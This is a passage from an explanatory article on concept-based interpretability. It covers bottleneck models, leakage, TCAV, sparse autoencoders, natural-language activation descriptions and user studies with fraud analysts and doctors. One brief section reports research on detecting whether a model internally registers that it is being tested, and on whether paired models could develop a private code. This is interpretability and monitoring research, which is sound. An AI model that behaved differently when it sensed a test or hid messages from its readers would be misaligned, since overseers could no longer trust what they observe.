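total loss = outcome loss + λ꜀ × concept loss + λᵢₙₜ × *L*ᵢₙₜ

*L*ᵢₙₜ is the outcome loss when true values replace all the predicted concepts. The outcome predictor therefore has to work well with true concepts, and the rest of the representation has to supply any information they lack. Independent training is the extreme case, in which λᵢₙₜ is so large that nothing else affects the outcome predictor.

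The main experiment used the bird data with only 22 attributes. An independent bottleneck model served as the low-leakage reference. The model compared with it had 500 free units alongside the concepts and a λᵢₙₜ of 5.

| | Independent bottleneck | Free units and *L*ᵢₙₜ |
|---|---|---|
| Species right | 47.6% | 73.3% |
| Mean AUC for the concepts | 0.939 | 0.937 |

The leaky model also did better over the whole course of corrections. Without *L*ᵢₙₜ, several leaky models hardly improved when corrected. The term also helped on four other tasks, at least for models in which a correction leaves the extra information intact. It did not solve the problem in models where a correction overwrites that information, as with the bank's 0.81. On a set of animal pictures with only 9 of 85 attributes, these models started out more accurate than the independent one but lost accuracy as they were corrected.

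This is good evidence that leakage need not ruin corrections. The evidence on explanations is weaker. Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five largest weights that each model used for each species. On average, the leaky and independent models shared 4.31 of the five, almost as many as the 4.45 shared by two independent models from different random starts. Without *L*ᵢₙₜ, the overlap was 2.01. But a unit's contribution depends on its value as well as its weight, and the free units' values had no fixed limits. Even if each contribution is small, 500 of them can add up. The leaky model got about 26 more birds right in every 100, and an explanation that lists only the 22 attributes can't account for much of that gain.

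Espinosa Zarlenga answers that partial explanations are still useful, and that with an incomplete list of concepts even a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions. The second claim seems wrong. A model that uses only an incomplete list of 22 attributes may often misidentify the bird, but those attributes still fully account for its answer. A bank with an incomplete list therefore has to choose between a worse decision that the concepts fully explain and a better one that they only partly explain. If it chooses the better decision, it can at least show analysts how much of the fraud score came from the free units.

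A model that relies on the country without showing it will also go wrong if thieves move from foreign payments to domestic ones, and users won't be able to tell why from the displayed concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that such concerns are legitimate but sets them aside as a problem of neural networks in general.

### When only some of the concepts get corrected

*L*ᵢₙₜ covers the case where somebody corrects everything, but an analyst with a queue of payments may check only one or two concepts. Suppose a model flags a payment if the behaviour is unusual and the customer has no good history. An honest payment has both "unusual behaviour" and "good customer history", but the model misses both. The two mistakes cancel out, so it correctly doesn't flag the payment. If the analyst corrects only "unusual behaviour", the model wrongly flags it. Correcting the history as well would fix this,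 but she can't do that if the concept isn't on the bank's list and only the free units carry it.

Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) prove in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* that a correction can increase the expected squared error by any amount, even if localisation holds exactly and sufficiency holds arbitrarily closely. Espinosa Zarlenga, who co-wrote the paper, had already conceded that these two conditions describe only the representation, and that the effect of a correction also depends on how the outcome predictor uses that representation.

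In their experiments, corrections did more harm when the list of concepts was less complete. *L*ᵢₙₜ reduced the harm from correcting all the concepts but did not reliably prevent harm from correcting only some of them. Verghese and colleagues therefore add a penalty whenever correcting one more concept raises the outcome loss. Training with both terms made harmful partial corrections substantially rarer and milder, without reducing accuracy on the concepts or the outcome.

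### Extra information in a concept without a boundary

Both sides of this dispute compare the predicted concept with a true one. For "unusual behaviour", the bank has only an analyst's tick, which does not record how unusual a payment is. Suppose the model gives 0.9 to payments that nine analysts in ten would call unusual, and 0.6 to payments that six in ten would. Among the payments with a tick, half belong to each group, and the fraud rates are 40 and 10 per cent respectively. Makonnen and colleagues' formula gives 0.063, the same value as for the hidden country code. Here, however, this does not indicate a fault in the model, because its values express a degree of unusualness that the tick was too coarse to record.

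The country might even be part of the concept. In the opening example, foreign payments got the lower value, which is suspicious because most people would find a foreign payment more unusual, if anything. If the values were reversed, with 0.89 for foreign and 0.81 for domestic, nobody could tell from the numbers whether the model was using the value to encode the country or whether the value reflected how an analyst would judge the payment.

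Espinosa Zarlenga's experiments include one dataset with ambiguous concepts, a collection of photographs in 717 scene categories with attributes such as "moist". But all the photographs in a category had the same attribute labels, which fixed in advance which categories counted as "moist", and the corrections came from the same labels. The experiment shows that the method can cope with rough labels, but it doesn't test what happens when the person correcting a concept applies it differently from the people who labelled the data.

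A bank could separate degree from leakage by having ten analysts label the same few hundred payments and using the share who tick the concept as *c* in the formula. If the model's 0.9 and 0.6 match these shares, the model's values add no information beyond the shares, so the measured leakage is zero. If the analysts tick unusual foreign and domestic payments equally often, the difference between 0.81 and 0.89 still counts as leakage. The estimate would be rough with so few payments, and the shares are meaningful only if the analysts share roughly the same concept. If half of them consider a foreign country unusual in itself and the rest don't, the same value can fit one group's concept but count as leakage under the other's.

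## Finding or describing the concept in a model that is already trained

A bank may already have a fraud-detection network that works well and that nobody wants to retrain. The network learned only from input features and fraud labels, so it has no unit named "unusual behaviour". Its internal activity may still differ between payments that analysts call unusual and other payments. To look for that difference, someone has to tell a program which concept they mean, but they can give examples or the concept's name instead of a definition.

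### A direction between two sets of examples

When a payment passes through a network, each layer turns it into a list of numbers, its activations. Kim and colleagues look for a direction in these numbers that corresponds to a concept. They call their method TCAV, for Testing with Concept Activation Vectors, and it works like this:

1. A person collects examples of the concept and a set of contrasts, usually random cases. Kim and colleagues ran some of their tests with only 30 images from a search engine.
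2. A program runs both sets through the network and records the activations at one layer.
3. It fits a linear classifier, which separates the two sets with a flat boundary. The concept vector is the direction at right angles to that boundary, pointing towards the examples.
4. For each case with a given outcome, it works out whether a small step in that direction would raise the network's score for the outcome.

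The last step uses a directional derivative:

*S*(*x*) = ∇*h*(*f*(*x*)) · *v*

Here *f*(*x*) is the list of activations for case *x*, *h* is the part of the network that computes the fraud score from them, and *v* is the concept vector, scaled to length 1. The gradient ∇*h* lists how fast the score rises with each activation. The TCAV score is the share of cases with that outcome for which *S*(*x*) is above zero.

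Suppose the layer has two units and the vector for "unusual behaviour" is (0.8, 0.6). For the £890 payment, the fraud score rises by 0.5 for each unit increase in the first activation and falls by 0.2 for each unit increase in the second. Then *S* = 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.28, so a step of 0.1 along the vector would raise the score by about 0.028. For another fraudulent payment, the two rates are 0.1 and −0.4, and *S* is −0.16. If *S* is positive for 85 of 100 fraudulent payments, the TCAV score is 0.85.

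The derivative is needed because a network can encode a concept without using it. A classifier might separate unusual from ordinary payments perfectly at some layer, while the later layers do not use the difference. In that case *S* would be close to zero.

Any two sets of cases produce a vector, even two random ones. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with new random contrasts each time, and use a t-test to check whether the average TCAV score differs from 0.5. With that many repeats, even a very small difference can pass the test. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.1, an average of 0.52 is more than four standard errors from 0.5. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar, 2022) describes a more demanding test, which compares the concept's scores with those obtained when random examples replace the concept's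 examples.

The score also depends only on the sign of *S*, so a concept that raises every fraud score slightly gets a 1. If the fraud score is a weighted sum of the layer's activations, the gradient is the same for every payment, and each vector can only score 0 or 1. A bank should also look at the size of *S*.

On well-known image networks, TCAV gave sensible results, such as that red matters for recognizing fire engines. Kim and colleagues also tested it in a case where the correct answer was known. They trained networks on pictures with captions. Some networks relied on the caption and others on the picture, and the TCAV scores closely matched what each network relied on.

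### When the examples share something else

The vector captures whatever separates the examples from the contrasts, which may not be what the person had in mind. Kim and colleagues made a vector for "CEO" from photographs and used it to sort pictures of stripes. The three pictures closest to "CEO" were all pinstripes, presumably because the photographs showed suits and ties.

The same could easily happen to a bank. Suppose 90 of the 100 payments that analysts marked as unusual are foreign, but only 5 of 100 random payments are. A classifier that only detects foreign payments would then separate the two sets with 92.5 per cent accuracy. The bank would conclude that its network responds to unusual behaviour, when it had measured the network's response to the country. The bank can rule this out by using comparison payments of which 90 per cent are also foreign, because the country alone then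 does no better than guessing.

Kim and colleagues use a similar idea in their relative concept vectors, which separate one concept from related ones, such as stripes from dots and meshes. Their sorting exercise is also a quick check. An analyst could look at the twenty new payments furthest along the vector and would probably notice if they had only a foreign shop in common.

A different problem arises if the concept isn't a single direction at that layer. Suppose one unit encodes how far an amount lies above or below what the customer normally spends. Ordinary payments have values near 0, the £890 payment has +3, and a thief's tiny test payment has −3. The two unusual payments lie on opposite sides of the ordinary ones, so no single cut-off on this unit separates them from the rest. A later layer might combine the two sides into a unit that rises with distance from 0 in either direction,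 and a concept vector would work there, so a failure at one layer is poor evidence that the network lacks the concept.

The bank could use several vectors, one for each kind of unusual behaviour, as with Soft-PNet's prototypes. Yeh and colleagues point out that networks with concepts built in from the start don't need to assume a linear direction, but that approach doesn't help with a network that already exists.

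### Whether the concepts account for the prediction

A high TCAV score shows that a concept is related to the outcome, but the network may depend mostly on something else. Yeh and colleagues describe a "completeness score" for a whole set of concept vectors. A program first measures how far each case lies along each vector. It then trains the best predictor it can from these measurements alone, sending them back through the rest of the network, and compares the accuracies:

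completeness = (accuracy from the concepts − accuracy of guessing) ÷ (accuracy of the network − accuracy of guessing)

If the network is right 90 per cent of the time, guessing 50 per cent, and predictions from the concepts alone 70 per cent, completeness is 0.5. Leaving out a single concept can take the score from 1 to 0, as in Yeh and colleagues' example, an odd-or-even task like the one with 20 secret columns.

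A high score doesn't show that the vectors mean what their names suggest. If a layer has 50 units, any 50 independent directions preserve everything in it, so they score 1 even if picked at random. The score is more informative for a short list of concepts whose meanings the bank has checked separately.

### Concepts that nobody asked about

People can test only the concepts they think of. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* introduced ACE, which searches for concepts without being given any. It cuts 50 images of one class into segments at three levels of detail, from 15 to 80 segments per image. It then runs every segment through the network, groups the segments with similar activations, and discards those that fit no group. It computes a TCAV score for each remaining group.

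For basketball, one of the classes tested, the most important group consisted of players' jerseys, not the ball. Jerseys appeared in 48 of the 50 training images the researchers inspected. Someone choosing concepts by hand would probably not think to test for jerseys, so this is an advantage of the method.

People also largely agreed on which segments belonged together, but they agreed less on what concept a group showed. Thirty participants picked the odd one out among six segments, and they were right 99 per cent of the time for ACE's groups and 97 per cent for concepts that people had labelled. When they described a group in one word, 56 per cent on average chose the most common word or a synonym of it. For one group, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head".

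ACE treats segments that resemble few others as noise and discards them. This would be especially harmful for "unusual behaviour", because a payment that resembles few others is what an analyst would call unusual. ACE would be better at finding common fraud patterns, such as a run of small payments to one shop.

### Learned dictionaries and single neurons

Later methods decompose the activations themselves. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rebuilds each list of activations as a weighted sum of a few directions from a long learned list, for example

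activations ≈ 2.1 × *d*₁₇ + 0.8 × *d*₄₀₂

Training favours accurate sums with few terms. A person or another model then examines the texts or images that produce the largest weight for *d*₁₇ and names that direction.

Researchers hoped that such a dictionary would contain one direction per human concept. However, *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a 2026 overview on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that different teams got different dictionaries from the same model. Directions also turned out to be less specific than their names suggested. A direction that researchers had named "God" might respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, and sometimes to text with no apparent connection. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved away from ambitious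 reverse-engineering towards solving specific problems.

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argued that the dictionaries were largely unnecessary, because the network's own neurons already have understandable meanings. The essay counts each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. It estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90 per cent of these positive and negative sides have one main job and another 7 per cent have two related jobs. Cammarata explains that many neurons that seem to mix concepts started with one concept and added related ones during training. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

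Cammarata acknowledges that these percentages depend on what counts as one job and on whether weak activations count. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines. The improvement over earlier work is also hard to measure. The Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that in 2023 Cammarata could interpret 1.7 per cent of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model, and now finds one main meaning in about 70 per cent of a sample of 500. The comparison with the 90 per cent for Qwen3-32B is even less exact, and *I Can See Everything*, a survey of the reactions, warns that it does not compare like with like. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind doubts that understanding part of what each neuron does will add up to a complete picture, since neurons could mean something different in combination.

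Even if Cammarata is right, the bank has a different problem. Describing a neuron means looking at what it responds to and then finding a description that fits, whereas the bank starts with its analysts' word and needs to know whether anything in the network matches it. Every neuron in a network could have a clear meaning, such as "foreign shop" or "third payment in an hour", without any of them matching the analysts' judgement of what is unusual. To check, the bank would have to compare each neuron's responses with the analysts' marks on new payments. Neither the one-word descriptions of ACE's groups nor Cammarata's estimates measure this agreement.

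### Turning activations into sentences

Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, has also changed its interpretability priorities. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that its interpretability team now focuses less on decomposing networks completely and more on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people learn less from reading a model's output and have more need to inspect its activations.

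*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method from the same company that turns activations into text. The method uses two copies of the language model under study. The first receives a list of activations and writes a description, and the second tries to rebuild the activations from that description alone. The pair is trained to rebuild the activations accurately, so nobody has to supply a list of concepts or correct descriptions.

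They measure the result by the share of variance explained:

1 − (error of the rebuilt activations ÷ error of always guessing the average activations)

They first train both copies on ordinary summaries of the text, which gives a value of about 0.3 to 0.4. Further training raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8. The measure doesn't require the descriptions to be readable, so the two copies could in principle develop a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of one, since paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French made the rebuilding only slightly worse.

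One of their cases involves an intermediate concept that nobody had defined. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before the answer began, and suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker because of weak cues. This led the researchers to training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language. The concept probably came from these examples.

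The descriptions also contain many false statements. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a specific source that the text didn't mention. Statements about the general theme were more often right than statements about details. Statements that recurred over several neighbouring words were also more likely to be true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the descriptions to form hypotheses and testing these by other means.

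One such test is to edit the description. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description of its activations mentioned "rabbit" before the second line began. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout the description, rebuilt the activations from both versions, and added the difference to the model's activations. The new rhyme appeared about half the time. This is evidence that the description captured something the model used, though incompletely or imprecisely.

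A concept with no observable true value is harder to check. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied whether a model's activations encode that it is being tested. Descriptions of the activations mentioned testing more often in tests than in real use, and less often after the researchers made some tests more realistic. A bank could examine "unusual behaviour" similarly, by changing a payment so that any analyst would find it more unusual and checking whether the description changes to match.

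The bank would first need a language model that reads payments as text, because both parts of the method start as copies of such a model. A fraud network that takes in columns of numbers has no words to build a description from. Even if a description contains the word "unusual", the word came from the model, so the bank still has to check whether its analysts would use it for the same payments.

### Asking for the concept by name

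A language model can also label cases directly. An engineer writes "Is this payment unusual?" above the details of a payment and records the model's answer as the label. The model was trained on many texts in which people use "unusual" without defining it, so its labels can contain information about the concept that the bank's features and outcomes don't.

Most research on such labels uses images. In *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) studied bottleneck models that learn their concepts from machine-written labels. The labels came from three models. CLIP maps an image and a phrase such as "red wing" to points in the same abstract space and scores the concept by how close the points are. Grounding DINO searches the image for whatever the phrase describes and draws a box around it. LLaVA answers a question about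 whether the concept is present.

Debole and colleagues compared the machine's labels with the datasets' reference labels on computer-drawn objects, celebrity faces and birds. The table gives precision and then recall, both as percentages averaged over the concepts. Precision is the share of the machine's "yes" labels that were right, and recall is the share of the true "yes" labels that the machine found.

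| Labelling model | Drawn objects | Faces | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 32 / 30 | 58 / 65 | 53 / 58 |
| Grounding DINO | 18 / 64 | 56 / 54 | 97 / 90 |
| LLaVA | 13 / 13 | 69 / 67 | 92 / 66 |

The drawn objects should have been the easiest, since their concepts are simple properties such as colour and shape. The five properties have 42 possible values in total, so picking one value at random for each property would score about 12 per cent, and LLaVA did hardly better. Debole and colleagues suspect that the artificial pictures were too different from the photographs in the models' training data. That is plausible, and if it is true, a bank could have the same problem, because a table of card payments may also differ from most of the text that a language model learned from.

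They chose small labelling models to keep costs down, and the best models of late 2026 are far more capable, so the figures are a poor guide to how well a machine could label these pictures now. Their other finding, which depends less on the quality of the labels, is that a model can predict outcomes well while predicting concepts poorly, as with reasoning shortcuts. The scores below compare two of the models trained on CLIP's labels with models trained on the reference labels. Outcome scores are F1 and concept scores are AUC, where guessing gives 0.5.

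| Task | Labels | Outcome | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | CLIP | 0.99 | 0.68 |
| Faces | Reference | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Birds | CLIP | 0.67 | 0.45 |
| Birds | Reference | 0.69 | 0.97 |

On the bird images, the model with CLIP's labels ranked the attributes slightly worse than chance, but it identified the species almost as well as the other model.

(These figures come from a follow-up by the same group. The 2025 paper gives much lower concept scores for what appear to be the same models, such as 0.25 for CLIP's labels on the birds. It calls them AUCs too, but they probably come from a different measure.)

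### Adding a few hundred human labels

The follow-up, *Concepts Worth Having* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2026), tries to repair the concepts with 340 images that people have labelled. The method ignores the machine's labels and keeps only the abstract space in which CLIP, or a newer image model called DINO, places the images. Even if CLIP mislabels whether a wing is red, it may still place birds with red wings close together.

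For each concept, a statistical method called a Gaussian process spreads the human labels through this space. How strongly a labelled image at point *a* influences a new one at point *b* depends on their similarity:

similarity = α² × exp(−distance(*a*, *b*)² ÷ 2ρ²)

The program learns α and ρ from the data. With α at 1, a labelled image at distance ρ has a similarity of 0.61, and one at three times that distance has 0.01. An image far from every labelled one therefore gets an uncertain prediction. The program uses this uncertainty to choose what people should label next. It starts with 40 labelled images and selects 60 more for labelling in each of five rounds, concentrating on the concepts with the most uncertain predictions.

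The table compares the AUC for the concepts on the three earlier datasets and on pictures of skin lesions, where the concepts are seven types of lesion.

| Training | Drawn objects | Faces | Skin lesions | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine labels, best of three models | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.91 |
| Ordinary bottleneck, 340 human-labelled images | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| New method with DINO, 340 images | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
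| Ordinary bottleneck, all images human-labelled | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.97 |

The second row may matter more to a bank than the third. On three of the four datasets, an ordinary bottleneck learned the concepts better from 340 human-labelled images than any model did from machine labels for the whole training set. The new method was much better still on the skin lesions, but only slightly better on the faces. Its probabilities were also much closer to the true frequencies, which helps an analyst decide which predicted concepts to check.

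Debole and colleagues also fitted a linear classifier to the same abstract space, which amounts to finding a concept vector. With DINO, the classifier did at least as well as the Gaussian process on the faces and the skin lesions. The Gaussian process adds little if the space already separates a concept along one direction.

The bank would need a space in which similar payments lie close together, and these experiments don't show where to get one. It could have a language model read each payment along with the customer's recent history and use the model's activations as that space. It is not known whether unusual payments would end up near each other there. The results on skin lesions are encouraging, because Debole and colleagues included skin lesions as a case where the space suits the concepts badly.

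### Whose meaning of "unusual" the model applies

A labelling model and an expert usually use colour words for a wing in the same way, so if they disagree, one of them is wrong. They may disagree about whether a payment is "unusual" because they use the word differently. A language model applies some mixture of the ways its training texts use the word, adjusted by later training and by the wording of the question. The bank's analysts may use it more narrowly. If the model labels a large hotel bill in August as unusual and the analysts don't, the model's label isn't factually wrong, but it can't replace theirs.

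The model may also lack the history that the analysts use. If it receives only "£890, Saturday 03:12, Lisbon", a nurse who works nights and flies to Lisbon every month gets the same label as a pensioner who never leaves Leeds. Adding the last 90 days of payments would help, but it would also determine the reference class and the time window.

Supplying the history doesn't guarantee that the model uses it. To test this, the bank could put the same payment in two prompts, one with the nurse's history and one with the pensioner's. If the label stays the same, the model is probably basing the label on general expectations.

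General expectations about fraud may also affect the label. Many texts that describe a foreign payment at three in the morning are about stolen cards, so a model may answer "unusual" because the payment resembles fraud in those texts. The concept label would then be a second prediction of fraud. It might be accurate, but an analyst would learn nothing from it beyond what she already knew from the fraud score. Payments that are rare but plainly honest, such as a deposit on a first house, would help to separate "unusual" from "resembles fraud".

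An analyst can bring the model's use of the word closer to her own by reviewing cases where they disagree. She labels a hundred payments, reads the ones on which the model disagrees, and adds a sentence to the prompt, such as "Compare with this customer's own spending" or "Ignore hotels during school holidays". Some disagreements may lead her to change her own label instead. She should set aside other labelled payments to test the final prompt, because her exceptions may easily fit only the cases she has read. The final prompt contains much of the definition that was missing at the start. Unlike a threshold rule, it can include phrases such as "much more than usual" that the model has to interpret, so a different model, or a later version of the same one, may apply it differently.

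Alternatively, an engineer can avoid the word "unusual". A language model represents each word in its vocabulary by a list of numbers. The engineer can add an invented word and adjust only its numbers until the model's answers to questions about that word match the analyst's marks. The invented word starts without the associations of "unusual", and it can appear in ordinary questions to the model. But its meaning comes entirely from the marked examples, so if nearly all of those are foreign payments, the word may come to mean "foreign", just as the "CEO" vector picked out pinstripes.

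## What people can do with explanations built on such concepts

A fraud analyst may like seeing "unusual behaviour" next to a fraud score, and it may help her understand the score, even if it doesn't improve her decisions. Researchers measure liking by asking people how useful or trustworthy an explanation seems, understanding by asking them to predict what the model will do, and decisions by checking how often people are right or how much their mistakes cost.

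### How many concepts a person can use

To measure understanding, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, recruited 125 people online and showed each ten photographs of scenes. Three groups ticked the concepts they saw in each picture, such as "bed" or "sofa", from a list of 8, 16 or 32. For each of four kinds of scene, a program added up the weights of the ticked concepts, and people then guessed which of the four the model had chosen. A fourth group saw example pictures of each kind of scene instead. In the table, a person's prediction is the scene with the highest total from the concepts they ticked.

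| Explanation | Concepts in the image that people found | Median time per image | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 s | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 s | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 s | 63.6% |
| Example pictures | – | 11.6 s | 60.0% |

Guessing would give 25 per cent. Ramaswamy and colleagues had chosen pictures for which ticks matching the dataset's labels always led to the model's choice, so someone who ticked correctly would have scored 100 per cent. More than a third of the predictions failed because people's ticks differed from those labels, even though many of the concepts were everyday objects. People's scores also varied so much that the small advantage over example pictures means little.

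When people could choose between short explanations and more accurate long ones, 82 per cent preferred 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and 6 per cent preferred 64. The paper recommends a limit of 32 based on these preferences, but people's ability to find the concepts had already dropped between 8 and 16. A bank would do better to aim for about ten, since ticking 32 concepts took people almost as long as fraud analysts in the studies below spend on a whole payment.

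### Explanations that change with the examples

A short explanation can still mislead people if it doesn't describe the model. Ramaswamy and colleagues explained one scene-recognition network twice, each time using a different collection of photographs with concept labels. With the first collection, the main concepts for "hockey arena" included "grandstand", "goal" and "ice rink". With the second, they were "plaything" and "road". Of the 123 neurons they named using both collections, 60 got very different names. For example, one neuron was named "pool table" with the first collection and "horse" with the second.

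They also computed a vector for each of 32 concepts from each collection and compared the two vectors for each concept by cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for directions at right angles. The average similarity was only 0.078, although the vectors generally separated their concepts well within their own collection. The collections contained very different pictures; for example, dogs appeared in 12 per cent of one and 0.5 per cent of the other. A bank could likewise get a different vector for "unusual behaviour" from this year's marked payments than from last year's, even if the network had not changed.

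Many of the concepts were also harder to learn than the outcomes they were supposed to explain. The measure was normalised average precision, which is higher when a classifier ranks true cases above false ones and is adjusted for how common each concept is. The median was 7.6 per cent for the concepts and 37.5 per cent for the scenes. For birds, it was 2.3 per cent for the attributes and 65.9 per cent for the species. The scene "bathroom" scored 43.3 per cent, but one explanation of it used "toilet" (39.9), "shower" (18.8) and three concepts that scored even lower. If a network recognises bathrooms more reliably than toilets, it probably doesn't recognise a bathroom by first finding the toilet.

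The comparison favours the scenes because their scores came from a network trained to recognise them. The researchers trained only a linear classifier for the concepts, on top of a general-purpose network. Some concepts might be easier to learn with a network trained specifically for them.

### Fraud analysts

The studies with fraud analysts measured decisions, but they tested feature scores rather than concepts. In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) had three professional analysts review real payments to an online retailer, all of which the retailer's model could not confidently classify. The analysts first saw only the payment details, then also the fraud score, and finally also the six features that most influenced the score. These explanations came from three methods, including SHAP.

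Half of the payments were fraudulent, so guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. The analysts were right 62 per cent of the time with the payment details alone, 51 per cent with the details and the score, and 57 to 60 per cent when they also had an explanation. The gain from adding explanations to the score was small enough that it could have been due to chance. Of the three explanation methods, the analysts rated TreeInterpreter most favourably, although they were least accurate with it.

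A year later, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) tested the same analysts again under more realistic conditions in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning*. Only 15 per cent of the payments were fraudulent, as in the analysts' normal work, and the analysts could pass a doubtful payment to a senior colleague. Each condition had 500 payments. The researchers also added two kinds of fake explanation. One listed random features, and the other listed irrelevant ones, such as the last two digits of an internet address.

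They measured decisions by the money lost. They assumed that approving a fraudulent $100 payment costs the retailer $300, and that blocking an honest one costs $80 because some blocked customers never return. The table gives the loss as a share of what the retailer would have earned from perfect decisions.

| Information shown | Loss | Average time | Analyst "sure" of the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
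| Payment details | 9.5% | 79 s | 12% |
| Details and fraud score | 8.9% | 51 s | 24% |
| Also SHAP | 9.7% | 67 s | 27% |
| Also TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 66 s | 33% |
| Also LIME | 11.6% | 58 s | 36% |
| Also random features | 9.0% | 56 s | – |
| Also irrelevant features | 9.7% | 62 s | – |

The real explanations made analysts slower and more confident, but didn't significantly change the losses. Confidence was a poor guide for choosing an explanation method, because both confidence and losses were highest with LIME. Accuracy was also a poor guide, because analysts with the score were right 82 per cent of the time, while approving every payment would have been right about 85 per cent of the time.

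The analysts saw the conditions in a fixed order, with the fake explanations last. Amarasinghe and colleagues suspect that the analysts had learned to ignore explanations by then. That makes it harder to compare the real explanations with the fake ones.

In interviews, the analysts asked for more context, such as how the highlighted features fitted with their past decisions. A concept like "unusual behaviour" might supply some of that context, since it involves a comparison. Balayan and Saleiro, who developed the concept-based model JOEL, co-wrote both papers, but neither study showed analysts JOEL's concepts.

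### Dermatologists

In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024), dermatologists diagnosed skin lesions with a system that named the features behind its diagnosis in dermatological terms. They were more confident in their own diagnoses and trusted the system more than with ordinary AI support. Both measures are subjective, and the fraud analysts became more confident without making better decisions.

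A follow-up, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), tested whether the explanations affected doctors' diagnoses. Each of 76 dermatologists diagnosed 16 images, first with only the AI's diagnosis and later with its explanation as well. Their balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to melanomas and harmless moles, rose from 79.9 to 82.7 per cent, or by less than half an image per doctor. The gain was statistically significant, but 20 doctors got worse and 22 stayed the same, while 34 improved. The doctors saw the same images both times, so a second look may account for some of the gain.

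Those doctors could read the concepts but not correct them. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025), 12 doctors with expertise in dermatology each judged ten images with a bottleneck model whose concepts they could read and correct. The model used 22 concepts, such as "plaque" and "scale", and was right about 70 per cent of the images. The doctors could change any concept with a slider and see whether the diagnosis changed.

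Seven of the 12 doctors used the sliders and made 93 changes. About half looked like corrections, and the rest like experiments to see how the model's output would change. The changes mostly brought the concepts closer to the dataset's labels, but only 14 of them altered the model's diagnosis, and its diagnoses didn't become more accurate overall. The doctors who used the sliders were right 78.6 per cent of the time, and the others 78.0 per cent. Every doctor had the concepts, so the study can't show whether concepts help compared with a diagnosis alone or no support.

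Furby and colleagues also treated agreement with the model as a sign of trust. The doctors agreed with its first diagnosis on 66 per cent of the images where they changed a concept and on 82 per cent of the others. Since the model was right 70 per cent of the time, Furby and colleagues conclude that the sliders helped doctors trust it to the right degree. But doctors probably use the sliders when they already disagree, which would produce the same pattern. The doctors' ratings of the explanations averaged 0.68 on a scale from 0 to 1, an ordinary score for that questionnaire.

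In a second experiment, 104 people without professional experience played blackjack with advice from a model. The model used precisely defined concepts, such as the total value of the player's cards. Seeing these concepts raised the share of correct moves from 84.6 to 91.0 per cent with an accurate model and from 78.1 to 81.4 per cent with a poorer one. Correcting the concepts brought no significant further gain, so the experiment provides no evidence that a precise definition is enough to make corrections useful. With 13 people per group, though, it could easily have missed a modest gain.

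### Emails and sparrows

For *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) ran much larger experiments than Furby and colleagues' study of doctors and included the comparison groups it lacked. The 705 participants were British people recruited online. In the first experiment, 363 participants classified emails as legitimate or fraudulent. In the second, 342 classified photographs of sparrows as one of two species.

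Each task had six concepts, three pointing to each outcome. For emails, "problem alert", "time pressure" and "attachment interaction" pointed to fraud, while "update notification", "operational tone" and "reply request" pointed to a legitimate message. The bird concepts were visible features, such as "striped chest" and "white throat". Each participant judged ten items, eight that the model classified correctly and two that it got wrong. Participants did not learn whether their answers were right. The table shows how often each group was right.

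| Support | Emails | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| The model's answer | 81% | 79% |
| The answer and the concepts | 83% | 82% |
| The answer and concepts that people could correct | 83% | 83% |

Someone who always copied the model would have scored 80 per cent. With emails, people did significantly better with any of the three kinds of support than without support, but no kind was significantly better than another. With birds, only the groups that saw concepts did significantly better than people without support, and they didn't do significantly better than people who saw only the answer. Averaged over all items, the evidence that concepts add anything to the model's answer alone is weak.

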